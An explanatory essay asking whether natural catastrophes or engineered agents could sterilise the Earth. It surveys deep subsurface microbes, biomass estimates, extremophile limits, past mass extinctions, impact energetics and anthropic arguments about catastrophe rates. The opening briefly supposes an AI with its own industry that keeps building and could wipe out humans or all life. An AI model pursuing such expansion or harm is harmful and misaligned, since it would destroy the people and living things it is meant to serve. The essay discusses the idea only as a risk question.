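# Could anything sterilise the Earth? Engineered agents and natural catastrophes compared

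## What sterilising the Earth would mean, and where life lives

Sterilising the Earth would mean killing every living thing on it, including the microbes that live in rock kilometres underground. Astronomers and geologists ask whether a natural event could do this, and usually consider asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and the ageing Sun. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence ask whether an engineered agent could do it. Such an agent is an artificial system that acts or multiplies on its own: an AI with its own industry, a machine that copies itself, or an engineered organism.

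People often confuse whether something could kill all humans with whether it could kill all life, partly because they assume nature would recover from a nuclear war or climate disaster even if humanity did not. Nature may well recover from an asteroid impact, which does its damage in a short time and leaves sunlight, water and minerals for whatever survives. It is not clear that nature would recover from a system that stays, gathers energy and goes on building. People just as often make the opposite mistake of assuming that anything that could kill everyone could also kill all life.

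The standard term in the field, existential risk, adds to the confusion. The review *Extinction of the human species*, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as a threat of premature extinction to Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. This definition does not cover bacteria, so a catastrophe could meet it in full and leave almost all of the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the places they inhabit) healthy.

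### Four levels of loss

It helps to separate four outcomes that "the end of life on Earth" can refer to.

1. Human extinction: every human being dies.
2. Loss of complex life: animals, plants and other many-celled organisms die out, while microbes carry on.
3. Loss of the surface biosphere: life ends on land, in soil and in the sea, microbes included.
4. Sterilisation: the deep biosphere dies as well, meaning the microbes in rock and sediment down to several kilometres below the land surface or the sea floor.

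Arguments against a smaller loss, such as human extinction, also count against larger ones, since sterilising the Earth would mean killing everyone on it. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that human extinction by AI would be harder to cause than many people believe. If so, sterilisation by AI would be harder still. But showing that a smaller loss could happen does not show that a larger one could.

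If something permanently cut off sunlight, plants and algae would die, then the animals and fungi that live on them, and people would starve unless they could grow food under lamps. The surface would freeze. These effects make a nearly complete case that the surface biosphere would be lost, but they do not show that the Earth would be sterilised. The planet's interior warms rock a few kilometres down, and some of the microbes there live on hydrogen that the rock itself produces.

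The ordering has one exception, because some complex life lives underground. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Team Totals Immense Amount of Carbon in "Zombie" Bacteria*, a press release on a ten-year survey of the Earth's interior, shows a nematode worm from 1.4 km down in a South African gold mine. A few animals could therefore still be alive underground after all life on the surface had died.

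### What there is to kill

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies to estimate the total mass of life on Earth at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Measuring only the carbon in living things allows organisms as different as trees and bacteria to be compared.

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Uncertainty (factor either way) |
|---|---|---|
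| Plants | 450 | 1.2 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 |
| Archaea (single-celled, a separate lineage from bacteria) | 7 | 13 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled, with a nucleus) | 4 | 4 |
| Animals | 2 | 5 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 |
| Total | 550 | 1.7 |

Humans make up 0.06 billion tonnes of this, roughly a ten-thousandth. Life on land accounts for about 470 billion tonnes and life in the sea for 6 billion. The deep subsurface holds most of the rest, around 15% of the total by this census. On land, Bar-On and colleagues count everything below eight metres as deep, which includes groundwater that an ordinary well would reach.

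By weight, then, killing the biosphere would mostly mean killing trees. This has been true only recently. McMahon and Parnell (2018), in *The deep history of Earth's biomass*, reconstructed the period from 2 billion to 400 million years ago, before plants spread over the land. They concluded that deep life then outweighed surface life by about ten to one, with a range from rough parity to fifteen to one. Most of the mass of life on Earth was underground for at least half of life's history.

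Cell numbers are a better guide than weight to how hard sterilisation would be, because sterilisation fails if even one population survives. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (2018) estimates that there are 2 to 6 × 10²⁹ cells under the continents alone. If a catastrophe killed all but one in a billion, at least 2 × 10²⁰ would still be alive.

### How much deep life there is

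Estimates of the mass of deep life disagree by more than a factor of ten, and past revisions have been large enough to give reason to doubt the current figures. In 1998 Whitman and colleagues estimated that the microbes in seabed sediment contained 303 billion tonnes of carbon. In 2012 Kallmeyer and colleagues estimated about 4 billion tonnes, with a range of 1.5 to 22 billion. The estimate fell largely because researchers had drilled in more kinds of places, including the open ocean, where little food reaches the sea floor and cells are scarce.

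Estimates of how much life lies under the continents have not collapsed in the same way and remain unsettled. In *Weighing the deep continental biosphere*, McMahon and Parnell (2014) scaled up more than a hundred counts of cells in groundwater to estimate between 10 and 100 billion tonnes of carbon, or 2 to 19% of all biomass. Their 2018 paper raised the range to between 20 and 200 billion tonnes after new work on how much groundwater there is. The scaling is the weakest step, because groundwater samples catch floating cells, while most cells probably cling to rock. *A glimpse of the paleome in endolithic microbial communities* reports that researchers have assumed anywhere between 1 and 10,000 attached cells for each floating one.

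The estimate of 2 to 6 × 10²⁹ cells came from a different method, based on heat flow, surface temperature, depth and rock type. Its authors also found that cell counts in groundwater do not appear to predict how many cells the subsurface holds, which is a fairly serious problem for the older approach. Combining their result with earlier work, they put all the bacteria and archaea on Earth, surface and deep together, at 23 to 31 billion tonnes of carbon. Bar-On and colleagues, publishing in the same year, had 77. (The lower figure has since acquired a life of its own: *A global perspective on bacterial diversity in the terrestrial deep subsurface* repeats it as the mass of deep life alone.)

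The survey behind the Marine Biological Laboratory release estimated that deep life alone contains 15 to 23 billion tonnes of carbon, 245 to 385 times the carbon in all living humans. A rough check supports this. In *Rapid metabolism fosters microbial survival in the deep, hot subseafloor biosphere*, Beulig, Schubert and colleagues (2022) assume 22 femtograms of carbon per cell (a femtogram is 10⁻¹⁵ grams) for microbes in the seabed. If the continental cells hold the same amount, they contain 4 to 13 billion tonnes of carbon in total. Adding the 10 billion tonnes that McMahon and Parnell allow for everything under the sea floor gives 14 to 23 billion.

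These lower estimates put the deep biosphere at 3 to 5% of living carbon rather than 15%. They look better founded, but the sampling is sparse enough that another large revision would not be surprising. The difference matters little for sterilisation, because even the low estimates imply more than 10²⁹ cells, spread under every continent and ocean.

### How deep, how hot, how dry

Heat is mainly what stops life from going deeper. *Living at the Extremes* (Merino, Aronson and colleagues, 2019) lists the measured records. The microbe *Methanopyrus kandleri*, from a deep-sea hot spring, grows at up to 122°C, which *Biotechnological Potential of Extremophiles*, a 2025 review, still gives as the record. Another microbe survives 130°C. The theoretical limit is near 150°C, where DNA and other large molecules fall apart in water, though researchers have had to raise the upper limit several times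 in the past fifty years.

Seabed sediment typically warms by about 30°C per kilometre of depth, so where the water above is near freezing, the sediment reaches the 122°C limit about four kilometres down. The limit is shallower where the crust is hotter and deeper in old, cool continental rock. Pressure seems to matter much less, since one species grows at 125 megapascals, more than the pressure in the deepest ocean trench.

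Biologists have not sampled as deep as life is presumed to extend. The deepest seabed samples came from about 2.5 km below the seafloor, in coal beds off Japan's Shimokita Peninsula. *Microbial Sulfate Reduction Potential in Coal-Bearing Sediments* reports up to about 1,000 cells per cubic centimetre in the coal there and 1 to 10 in the surrounding sediment. On land, *A global deep terrestrial biosphere core microbiome* (González-Rosales, Rezaei Somee and colleagues, 2025) combines genetic data from groundwater at 19 sites in nine countries. Its deepest sample came from 3,136 metres, in a South African gold mine, but only 6 of its 174 datasets came from below 2,000 metres. Biologists therefore know least about the deepest part of the biosphere, which matters most to sterilisation.

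DNA from such depths does not prove that anything there is alive, because, as *Microbial ecology of the deep terrestrial subsurface* warns, it can be a relic of dead cells. The experiment by Beulig and colleagues is valuable because it measured microbial activity. They used sediment from the Nankai Trough off Japan, where a drill ship had reached a layer at about 120°C, 1,177 metres below the sea floor. The team mixed the sediment with sterile, oxygen-free artificial seawater, added radioactive sulphate or radioactive dissolved carbon, and measured how much of it the microbes processed. They ran well over 700 samples and controls, some of them with the microbes killed beforehand, and found activity clearly above background even in material from the hottest layers. However, the hottest incubations ran at 95°C and some samples received extra food, so the rates show what the microbes can do,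 not exactly what they were doing at 120°C. Very few cells live there. Their number falls from over 10,000 per cubic centimetre to under 500 as the sediment warms past 50°C.

Other hazards also affect microbes less than one might expect. A few grays of ionising radiation (one gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram of tissue) will kill a person. *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* (Schulze-Makuch, Airo and Schirmack, 2017) lists tolerances of nearly 1,000 grays for the German cockroach, about 15,000 for the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* and 30,000 for *Thermococcus gammatolerans*, a microbe from a hot vent on the sea floor.

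Dryness comes closer to a true limit. Biologists measure it as water activity, the share of water that is free for a cell to use. Pure water has a value of 1, and water saturated with table salt about 0.75. Microbes in culture stop metabolising at around 0.6, but Merino and colleagues cite active microbes at about 0.4 in a magnesium-rich brine under the Mediterranean.

Schulze-Makuch and colleagues distinguish limits that destroy an organism from those that only suspend its activity. Too much heat destroys an organism, while cold and drying can leave it dormant until conditions improve. An organism that can survive freezing and thawing has, in principle, no lower temperature limit. Some tardigrades, the tiny animals used as the benchmark in a well-known calculation about natural catastrophes, have survived cooling almost to absolute zero.

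### Living without the Sun

Most organisms get their energy from sunlight, directly or by eating something that did. Deep microbes need another source, such as hydrogen. At least two processes in rock produce it without light, air or anything living. In radiolysis, radiation from the slow decay of uranium, thorium and potassium in the crust splits nearby water molecules and releases hydrogen. In serpentinisation, water reacts with certain iron-rich rocks to form hydrogen.

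Microbes that use hydrogen as a fuel need something to react it with. Methanogens, which are archaea, combine it with carbon dioxide to produce methane and enough energy to live on. They can also build their cells from carbon dioxide, so they need no food made by other organisms. The bacterium *Desulforudis audaxviator*, first detected about three kilometres down in a South African mine, reacts its fuel with sulphate instead and can also make its own organic matter. González-Rosales and colleagues found both kinds among four core populations that recur in deep groundwater around the world. They also found signs that making organic matter this way, without relying on other organisms for food, becomes more important with depth.

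Less of the deep biosphere could do without the surface than the phrase "life without sunlight" implies. McMahon and Parnell note that much of it ultimately gets its carbon from photosynthesis. Microbes in seabed sediment mostly eat the remains of plankton, and cells are far more common near the continents, where more of those remains get buried. Even a microbe that eats hydrogen may depend on the surface if it also needs sulphate, because sulphate in continental rock comes partly from minerals that weathered in oxygen made by plants and algae. Methanogens living on hydrogen made by rock are the clearest example of life that doesn't need the surface, but nobody seems to have a good figure for their share of the deep biosphere.

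There is evidence that such independence can last. *Subsurface Life on Earth as a Key to Unlock Extraterrestrial Mysteries* (Vidal, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) describes life that depends on reactions between water and rock in South African fracture water that has been out of contact with the surface for more than a billion years, though the microbes may not have been there for all of that time. *Desulforudis* genomes from Africa, North America and Asia are also evidence, because they are nearly alike even though the populations appear to have separated between 165 and 55 million years ago.

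### Enduring and reproducing

A dried tardigrade or a bacterial spore survives without feeding or multiplying, and damage accumulates until it revives or dies. A community of methanogens with a steady supply of hydrogen reproduces and replaces its dead, so it can persist for as long as the supply lasts.

Deep life is hard to classify because much of it lives so slowly. Vidal and colleagues estimate that a deep cell uses tens to hundreds of zeptowatts (a zeptowatt is 10⁻²¹ watts), one million to ten million times less than a resting laboratory *E. coli*. The cells use this energy for repair and hardly grow. Replacing the living mass takes hundreds to thousands of years, whereas a well-fed *E. coli* culture doubles in 20 minutes. In an extreme example, most of the Shimokita coal microbes are thought to be holdovers from the soil of a forest that sank and was buried more than 20 million years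 ago. *Cultivable microbial community in 2-km-deep, 20-million-year-old subseafloor coalbeds* reports that some of them grew again in a bioreactor over about 1,000 days. They are alive and can multiply, but nothing renews their food supply.

Microbes in the hot sediment of the Nankai Trough cannot survive by lying dormant, because heat damages their proteins and DNA so fast that they have to repair themselves constantly. Beulig and colleagues estimate that the living biomass there turns over within days to a few years. The heat also breaks down old organic matter into acetate, which gives the microbes plenty to eat. Without this food they would probably die quickly, while their relatives in cold mud could survive for a very long time.

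An organism can survive a temporary disaster by outlasting it, as a spore does, but a permanent change, such as a hotter Sun or machines that never leave, would eventually kill anything that can only endure. Lasting survival would then require a community that can feed itself where it is. Buried plankton would feed some seabed microbes for a very long time after photosynthesis stopped, since sediments more than 100 million years old still support life. Radiolysis would supply hydrogen for even longer, because uranium-238, one of the main sources of the radiation that drives it, has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years.

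## The case that life outlasts natural catastrophes

Life has existed on Earth for nearly four billion years and has survived asteroid impacts, eruptions that went on for hundreds of thousands of years, and glaciations that reached the equator. The case that no sudden natural disaster could end life rests on this record and on physics. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) calculated how much energy it would take to kill the hardiest animals in the sea, and found almost nothing in our part of the galaxy that could deliver it.

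### What past catastrophes killed

Sixty-six million years ago, an asteroid 10 to 15 km across struck what is now Mexico's Yucatán peninsula and left the Chicxulub crater, about 200 km wide. Around 75% of species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring* describes what happened on land. Debris falling back through the atmosphere released a pulse of heat that started wildfires, acid rain fell, and then dust, soot and sulphur blocked the sunlight and caused a long winter.

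Geologists still argue about which of these killed the most life. Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, measured sulphur in the crater and in the fallout layer elsewhere, and estimated that the impact released about 67 billion tonnes in total. That is a fifth of the leading earlier estimate, and the smaller amount would have caused a milder winter.

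In the ocean, cold may not have mattered much anyway. Ying, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, simulated the century after the impact with a model that follows about a hundred types of plankton. The surface of the sea cooled from 26°C to 12°C within three years, the growth of new plankton fell by 99.5%, and 78% of the types died out. The team then separated the causes. When they dimmed the light but held the water at its old temperature, most of the extinctions still happened. When they cooled the water but left the light alone, most types survived except near the poles. Carbon dioxide made almost no difference, though the model leaves out any direct harm from acid water. (The light levels came from an earlier study that assumed the higher sulphur figure, but in that study dust did most of the dimming, so the result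 probably stands.)

Darkness kills by cutting off energy, and most survivors needed little energy or had more than one way of getting it. In the model, only the smallest plankton survived. In the fossil record, the survivors among two badly hit groups of plankton could all feed in several ways. Many diatoms and dinoflagellates can also lie dormant. Once the light returned, plankton bloomed again within years. *Life before impact in the Chicxulub area* reports that even the crater became habitable within the first few years.

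The extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago, was worse and worked differently. Eruptions in Siberia covered a vast area in lava and released enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* puts the atmospheric concentration at up to about 4,000 parts per million, ten times today's, and reports warming of more than 10°C and the loss of 80 to 90% of marine animal species. Warm water holds less oxygen, and animals living in it need more. The warming also slowed the circulation that carries oxygen downwards. Wignall and Bond (2023), in *The great catastrophe*, review evidence that oxygen ran out everywhere from shallow shelf seas to the deep ocean floor, and that in places the water filled with hydrogen sulphide. Many of the losses came in two pulses about 55,000 years apart. Heat may have killed more of the surface dwellers in the first pulse,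 and lack of oxygen may have killed more of the deeper ones in the second. Acidification may also have contributed, but the chemical evidence conflicts.

The worst known catastrophe for animals benefited some other organisms. Bacteria, including some that live without oxygen, partly replaced algae in the plankton. Eruptions like those linked to this catastrophe recur every 20 to 30 million years on average, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

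Supervolcanoes are a much weaker candidate. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago and threw out at least 2,800 cubic kilometres of magma in about two weeks, hundreds of times more than the largest eruption of modern times. Some researchers argued that the resulting volcanic winter nearly wiped out humanity. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, tested the idea in Lake Chala in eastern Africa, where the mud forms a dark and a light layer every year. They found a film of Toba's ash 0.3 mm thick. Just above it was an unusually thick layer of diatoms, which bloom when cool, dry weather mixes the lake. The layers show modest cooling and a sharp drought, both over in less than two years. This evidence covers only one region, but it is where the near-extinction supposedly happened. Clarkson, Harris and colleagues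 (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found signs of people much closer to the volcano before and after the eruption.

All of these were brief compared with the global glaciations. Once ice spreads far enough towards the equator, it reflects so much sunlight that the planet keeps cooling and more ice forms, until most of the surface is frozen. Tasistro-Hart, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Four-million-year Marinoan snowball shows multiple routes to deglaciation*, dated volcanic ash in Namibian rocks and found that the later of the two great glaciations lasted about 4 million years, ending 635 million years ago. The earlier one lasted 56 million years. Volcanoes went on releasing carbon dioxide, and frozen rock weathers too slowly to absorb much of it, so the gas built up until the ice melted.

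Algae and other complex cells could hardly have stayed dormant for 56 million years, so they must have kept growing somewhere. *Mid-latitudinal habitable environment for marine eukaryotes* lists the proposed refuges, including a belt of open water at low latitudes and pools that formed where dark dust on the ice absorbed sunlight and melted holes. It is still unsettled whether the equatorial ocean froze over, according to *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*. Animals may have survived the freeze too. *Animal survival strategies in Neoproterozoic ice worlds* cites genetic estimates that the first animals appeared 800 to 850 million years ago, before either glaciation, though the oldest widespread animal fossils are much younger.

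### Why the damage stops near the surface

None of these causes of death is very effective underground. Darkness doesn't affect microbes that live on hydrogen from rock, and a few dark years or decades would make little difference to those that eat buried plankton, which took millions of years to accumulate. If the surface froze, the rock a few kilometres down would stay as warm as before. Losing oxygen would not harm microbes that never use it. Sloan and colleagues think it unlikely that any disaster could acidify the whole ocean, let alone the water in the rock below.

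Heat is more dangerous, since deep life in some places is already near its upper temperature limit. But heat travels through solid rock very slowly. In typical rock, surface warming takes roughly 30,000 years to spread one kilometre down and four times as long to spread two. A hot spell of a few centuries would barely reach most of the deep biosphere.

An impact can affect deep life directly by breaking and heating the rock it lives in. Cockell, Schaefer and colleagues (2021), in *Shaping of the Present-Day Deep Biosphere at Chicxulub by the Impact Catastrophe*, studied a core drilled from the crater to more than 1,300 metres below the sea floor. The impact raised the core's granite from a depth of 8 to 10 km, where it was probably already too hot for life. The granite then stayed at 250°C or more for at least 200,000 years. It was certainly sterile at first, but small numbers of microbes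 live there today. They are more abundant in the broken, porous rock that the impact deposited on top, so the impact eventually created some good habitat. The crater covers less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's surface, so deep life almost everywhere else was untouched.

### The energy needed to heat the oceans

The mass extinctions show what disasters of a certain size do. Sloan and colleagues asked how large a disaster would have to be to kill everything. They assumed tardigrades would be the last survivors and looked for the way of killing them all that would take the least energy.

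"The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events" first rules out radiation as a way to sterilise the Earth. A tardigrade can withstand about 6,000 grays, and water reduces the intensity of gamma rays at depth D by a factor of exp(−μD), where μ depends on the energy of the rays. The oceans would be about 2.5 km deep if spread evenly over the planet. Any burst strong enough to deliver a lethal dose under more than a few metres of water would boil the oceans before it killed the tardigrades. Stripping away the atmosphere would take even more energy, which leaves heat as the remaining threat to consider.

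The oceans hold about 1.35 × 10²¹ kg of water, and warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes 4,184 joules. Warming the whole ocean by 1°C therefore takes 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules, and warming it by 100°C takes 5.6 × 10²⁶. Sloan and colleagues then asked which events could deliver that much, assuming that all the energy reaching the planet goes into the water and spreads evenly. These assumptions overstate an event's power to sterilise the ocean, because a real impact would put much of its energy into rock and debris, and would heat the top of the ocean most.

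| Event | Condition | Rate per billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | At least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg | At most about 10⁻⁵ |
| Supernova (exploding star) | Within 0.04 parsec | About 0.01 near the galactic centre, less here |
| Gamma-ray burst | Within 13.8 parsecs, with a jet aimed at Earth | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Passing star | Close enough to disrupt Earth's orbit | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

An asteroid of 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kg, at an ordinary density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre, would be nearly 120 km across. It would have about 500 to 1,600 times the mass of the Chicxulub asteroid if the two had the same density. Vesta and Pallas, two of the largest asteroids, each have more than a hundred times the required mass, so the argument depends on how rarely anything that size hits the Earth. Impacts of objects hundreds of kilometres across happened mainly early in the planet's history.

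Supernovae are easier to rule out. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. If it exploded as a supernova, which it is too small to do, it would warm the oceans by about 0.1°C. The nearest star that might become a supernova is in the system IK Pegasi, about 150 light years away, and by the same calculation it would warm the oceans by roughly 0.0001°C.

Gamma-ray bursts reach further because they concentrate their energy into narrow jets. With the values that Sloan and colleagues give, 10⁴⁴ joules in a jet two degrees wide, a burst would have to be within about 5 parsecs to heat the oceans by 100°C. Their figure of 13.8 parsecs seems to be an error, and correcting it makes a sterilising burst even less likely.

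Much more distant explosions could still do serious harm at the surface by destroying ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. According to *Extinction of the human species*, supernovae or bursts near enough to do this occur every 250 to 500 million years. If that rate has held, life has survived at least eight of them. Water and rock stop ultraviolet light, so organisms on the deep-sea floor or underground would be safe.

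A passing star could pull the Earth out of its orbit and leave it to freeze in the dark. Even then, Sloan and colleagues expect life around hot vents on the sea floor to survive for something like billions of years.

The paper's abstract describes the lethal event as boiling all the water in the oceans, but 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules is only enough to heat the water by 100°C. Turning it to steam would take about 3 × 10²⁷ joules more, so quoting the first figure as the energy needed to boil the oceans away understates it by a factor of more than six. The lower figure makes the paper's argument conservative, because an event that vaporised the oceans would have to be larger and rarer still.

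Sloan and colleagues also conclude that complete sterilisation has a probability below 10⁻⁷ per billion years, but their limit for asteroids alone is 10⁻⁵. The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the lowest limit their results support is 10⁻⁵, or one in a hundred thousand. That is still very small, but it comes from extending the relation between crater size and impact frequency to bodies over a thousand times heavier than those for which they had a direct rate, and it covers only direct heating. They allow that a smaller shock might set off a runaway greenhouse effect, which they suppose would lower the energy threshold about a hundredfold.

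### Tardigrades have to eat

Smithsonian magazine's *What Would It Take to Wipe Out All Life on Earth?* called these conclusions too optimistic. Tardigrades cannot stay dormant for ever, and when active they eat algae and other organisms less hardy than themselves. If a disaster left only tardigrades, they would starve. The article argued that a small working biosphere has to survive, not just a single tough species.

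The objection is right about tardigrades. *A computational structural study on the DNA-protecting role* gives about ten years as the limit for survival in the dried state, and the tolerance of 150°C lasts only a few minutes. Sloan and colleagues' evidence on heat also comes from dried animals, whereas a tardigrade in a heating ocean is wet. Sørensen-Hygum, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling extreme desiccation tolerance in a marine tardigrade*, point out that most tests have used species from damp places on land and that little is known about marine ones. They dried a seashore species for up to a year and many animals recovered, but this is little evidence that tardigrades could survive hot water at the bottom of the sea.

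Deep microbes are much better candidates for survival. Methanogens living on hydrogen from rock don't need algae or other prey. They can also tolerate more heat. The oceans average about 4°C, so the energy in the calculation would bring them to just over 100°C. *Methanopyrus kandleri* grows at 122°C, so the temperature alone might not kill it. According to Smithsonian magazine, even if the oceans boiled away, enough microbes might survive deep in the rock to resettle the surface after it cooled.

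Not all deep rock holds such microbes. Cockell and colleagues found no sign of methanogens in the Chicxulub core, and many of the bacteria there appear to live by reacting sulphur compounds with nitrate. But the argument only needs self-sufficient communities to exist in some places. Because these communities are deep underground, it matters how long the heat from a catastrophe lasts. An ocean at 100°C could kill every tardigrade in an afternoon, but the surface would have to stay hot for something like a hundred thousand years to kill microbes two kilometres down. Total energy is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because a smaller disaster that keeps the planet hot could kill more than a larger one that lets it cool.

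### Why four billion years of survival proves less than it seems to

We cannot conclude that sterilising disasters are rare from the fact that life has survived for nearly four billion years. Observers can exist only where life has survived, so every observer will find an unbroken record of survival, whether such disasters are common or rare.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that a catastrophe strikes a planet with probability P, and that observers still appear afterwards with probability Q. If no catastrophe strikes, observers appear for certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an observer finds the catastrophe in the planet's past is

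PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which is smaller than P whenever Q is less than one. With P at one half and Q at one tenth, half of all planets suffer the catastrophe but only about 9% of observers find it in their history. For permanent sterilisation Q is zero, so no observer ever finds one, even if P is very close to one.

The same effect distorts the record of lesser disasters. The paper argues that only a fairly narrow range of impacts 66 million years ago could have led to the evolution of humans, so the size of the Chicxulub asteroid is not quite a random sample of what hits planets like ours. Fossils are still good evidence of how darkness or lost oxygen kills, but they are much less reliable evidence of how often worse disasters happen.

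Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that the effect cannot distort. For impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, they rely on direct measurements. For example, astronomers can count explosions in distant galaxies, which had no influence on whether anyone would be here to count them. The effect therefore does not distort the burst rates that Sloan and colleagues use. Their asteroid rate is more vulnerable to the effect because it relies on craters on the Earth. Craters on the Moon would be a better guide.

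Assessing more exotic disasters requires other evidence. Physicists have speculated about tiny black holes, or lumps of "strange" matter, that could destroy a planet. If these were common, some of the Sun's other planets would probably be gone, and astronomers would see fewer very old stars. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, would destroy everything it reached. It is the hardest case to assess because it would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere.

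Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation to make this case. Suppose that such catastrophes destroy any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region is still intact after a time t is then e^(−t/τ), which falls quickly if τ is short. Most observers would then find themselves on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. If τ were one billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times more likely to last long enough to produce observers than one that formed after 9.1 billion years, as the Earth did, given the same time for life to evolve on each.

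To turn this into a limit, they took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, f(t), and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ) to get the formation dates observers should expect to find. The result doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve, which helps because nobody knows the distribution of that time. They then asked how often an observer would find a planet as young as ours. The answer rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99%, and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They rounded the last figure to get their headline limit of one sterilising event per billion years.

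The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If the danger starts at a planet's birth and stays constant, late planets have the same chance of survival as early ones, so the date of formation is no evidence of how large the danger is. Kent later withdrew the comment, but the point is sound for disasters of that sort. It does not apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not planets had formed there, and which is the case Tegmark and Bostrom need the argument for. Alexey Turchin, who writes on existential risk, adds that the argument does not work for the question of whether the Earth stays habitable.

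Tegmark and Bostrom also claim somewhat more than their limit supports when they write that life on Earth is highly unlikely to meet such an end in the next billion years. If τ were 2.5 billion years, which their data only just exclude at 95% confidence, the chance over that period would be about one in three. The limit is far more reassuring over shorter periods, since even with τ at 1.1 billion years, the chance in any one century is about one in ten million.

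The argument applies only to disasters whose frequency does not depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology. These become dangerous only once someone has developed them, so the Earth's age and the long survival of life on it are not evidence of how great that danger is.

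## The case that natural events can sterilise the planet

A natural event has already made the whole Earth uninhabitable at least once. About 4.51 billion years ago, a body perhaps the size of Mars hit the planet. The debris formed the Moon, and the Earth's surface became a deep ocean of molten rock that would have killed anything living there. Abramov, Medvegy and colleagues (2026), in *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, treat this impact as a hard limit on how old today's life can be. Nothing that large will hit the Earth again while the planets keep their present orbits. The case that natural events could still sterilise the planet therefore depends on smaller impacts, the Sun, and whether those orbits change.

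Smaller impacts were common at first. Abramov and colleagues assumed a deliberately heavy bombardment and estimated that about 40 impacts between 4.5 and 4.29 billion years ago were large enough to vaporise the oceans, most of them early in that period. They call these "global sterilization events", meaning only that the oceans boiled away. *The Archean atmosphere* gives a middle estimate of about 4.3 billion years ago for the last such impact.

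### How an impact boils the sea

If a body several hundred kilometres across hit the Earth at 17 km per second, part of it and part of the ground it struck would turn to vapour and molten spray, which would spread around the planet. The Earth would then have an atmosphere of vaporised rock at 1,200°C or more. This atmosphere would radiate heat into space and onto the sea, and molten droplets raining out of it would carry more heat into the water. Citron and Stewart (2022), in *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth*, estimate that the rock vapour would cool within 1 to 100 years.

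As the sea boils, its own steam presses down on the water that is left. A fully evaporated ocean would press on the ground with about 270 times today's atmospheric pressure, and since water under pressure boils at a higher temperature, the last of the sea has to get far hotter than 100°C. The rock vapour also goes on heating the steam. Zahnle, Lupu and colleagues (2020), in *Creation and Evolution of Impact-generated Reduced Atmospheres of Early Earth*, write the energy needed as

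E = M(Q + cΔT),

where M is the mass of the ocean (1.4 × 10²¹ kg), Q the heat that turns a kilogram of water to steam (2.5 million joules), c the heat that warms a kilogram of steam by one degree (2,000 joules), and ΔT the warming, about 1,500°C. This comes to roughly 8 × 10²⁷ joules. If half of the impact's energy reaches the water, a body of about 1.1 × 10²⁰ kg would be enough. Made of ordinary rock, it would be about 410 km across.

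The steam then has to cool before it can rain out. It loses about 150 watts per square metre by Zahnle and colleagues' figures, so losing 8 × 10²⁷ joules takes around 3,000 years. Sleep and Zahnle (1998) point out in *Refugia from asteroid impacts on early Mars and the early Earth* that the oceans protect life in a smaller impact by absorbing the heat, but prolong the disaster in one large enough to vaporise them.

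If the impact is too small to vaporise the whole ocean, the remaining water stays fairly cool because the hot steam above it does not mix downwards. Zahnle and colleagues calculate that relatively little of the steam's heat gets through. Sloan and colleagues assume even heating, so this is another reason to think their asteroid threshold is too low.

*Effect of a giant meteorite impact on Paleoarchean surface environments and life* (Drabon, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) examines geological traces of an impact of this middling kind. About 3.26 billion years ago, a body 50 to 200 times larger than the Chicxulub asteroid struck the Earth, evaporating part of the ocean and darkening the sky. The darkness and evaporation probably harmed microbes living on sunlight in shallow water. Life in the deeper ocean suffered less, and microbes that feed on iron bloomed for a while afterwards.

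The impact of a body thousands of kilometres across also melts the crust. Molten rock fills the crater, and hot debris melts more ground around it. The rock vapour then condenses on top. In almost all of Citron and Stewart's simulations, the condensed rock would form a layer more than a kilometre thick if spread evenly over the globe.

### How large the impactor has to be

Estimates of the heat needed to boil off the sea agree to within about a factor of two, but researchers disagree over how much of the impact's energy reaches the water. Norman Sleep and colleagues in 1989, and later Zahnle and colleagues, assumed that between a quarter and a half does. Svetsov simulated such impacts in two dimensions in 2005 and, as Citron and Stewart report, found that only 4 to 10% of the energy went into the rock vapour, though another 12 to 27% went into the layer of hot debris.

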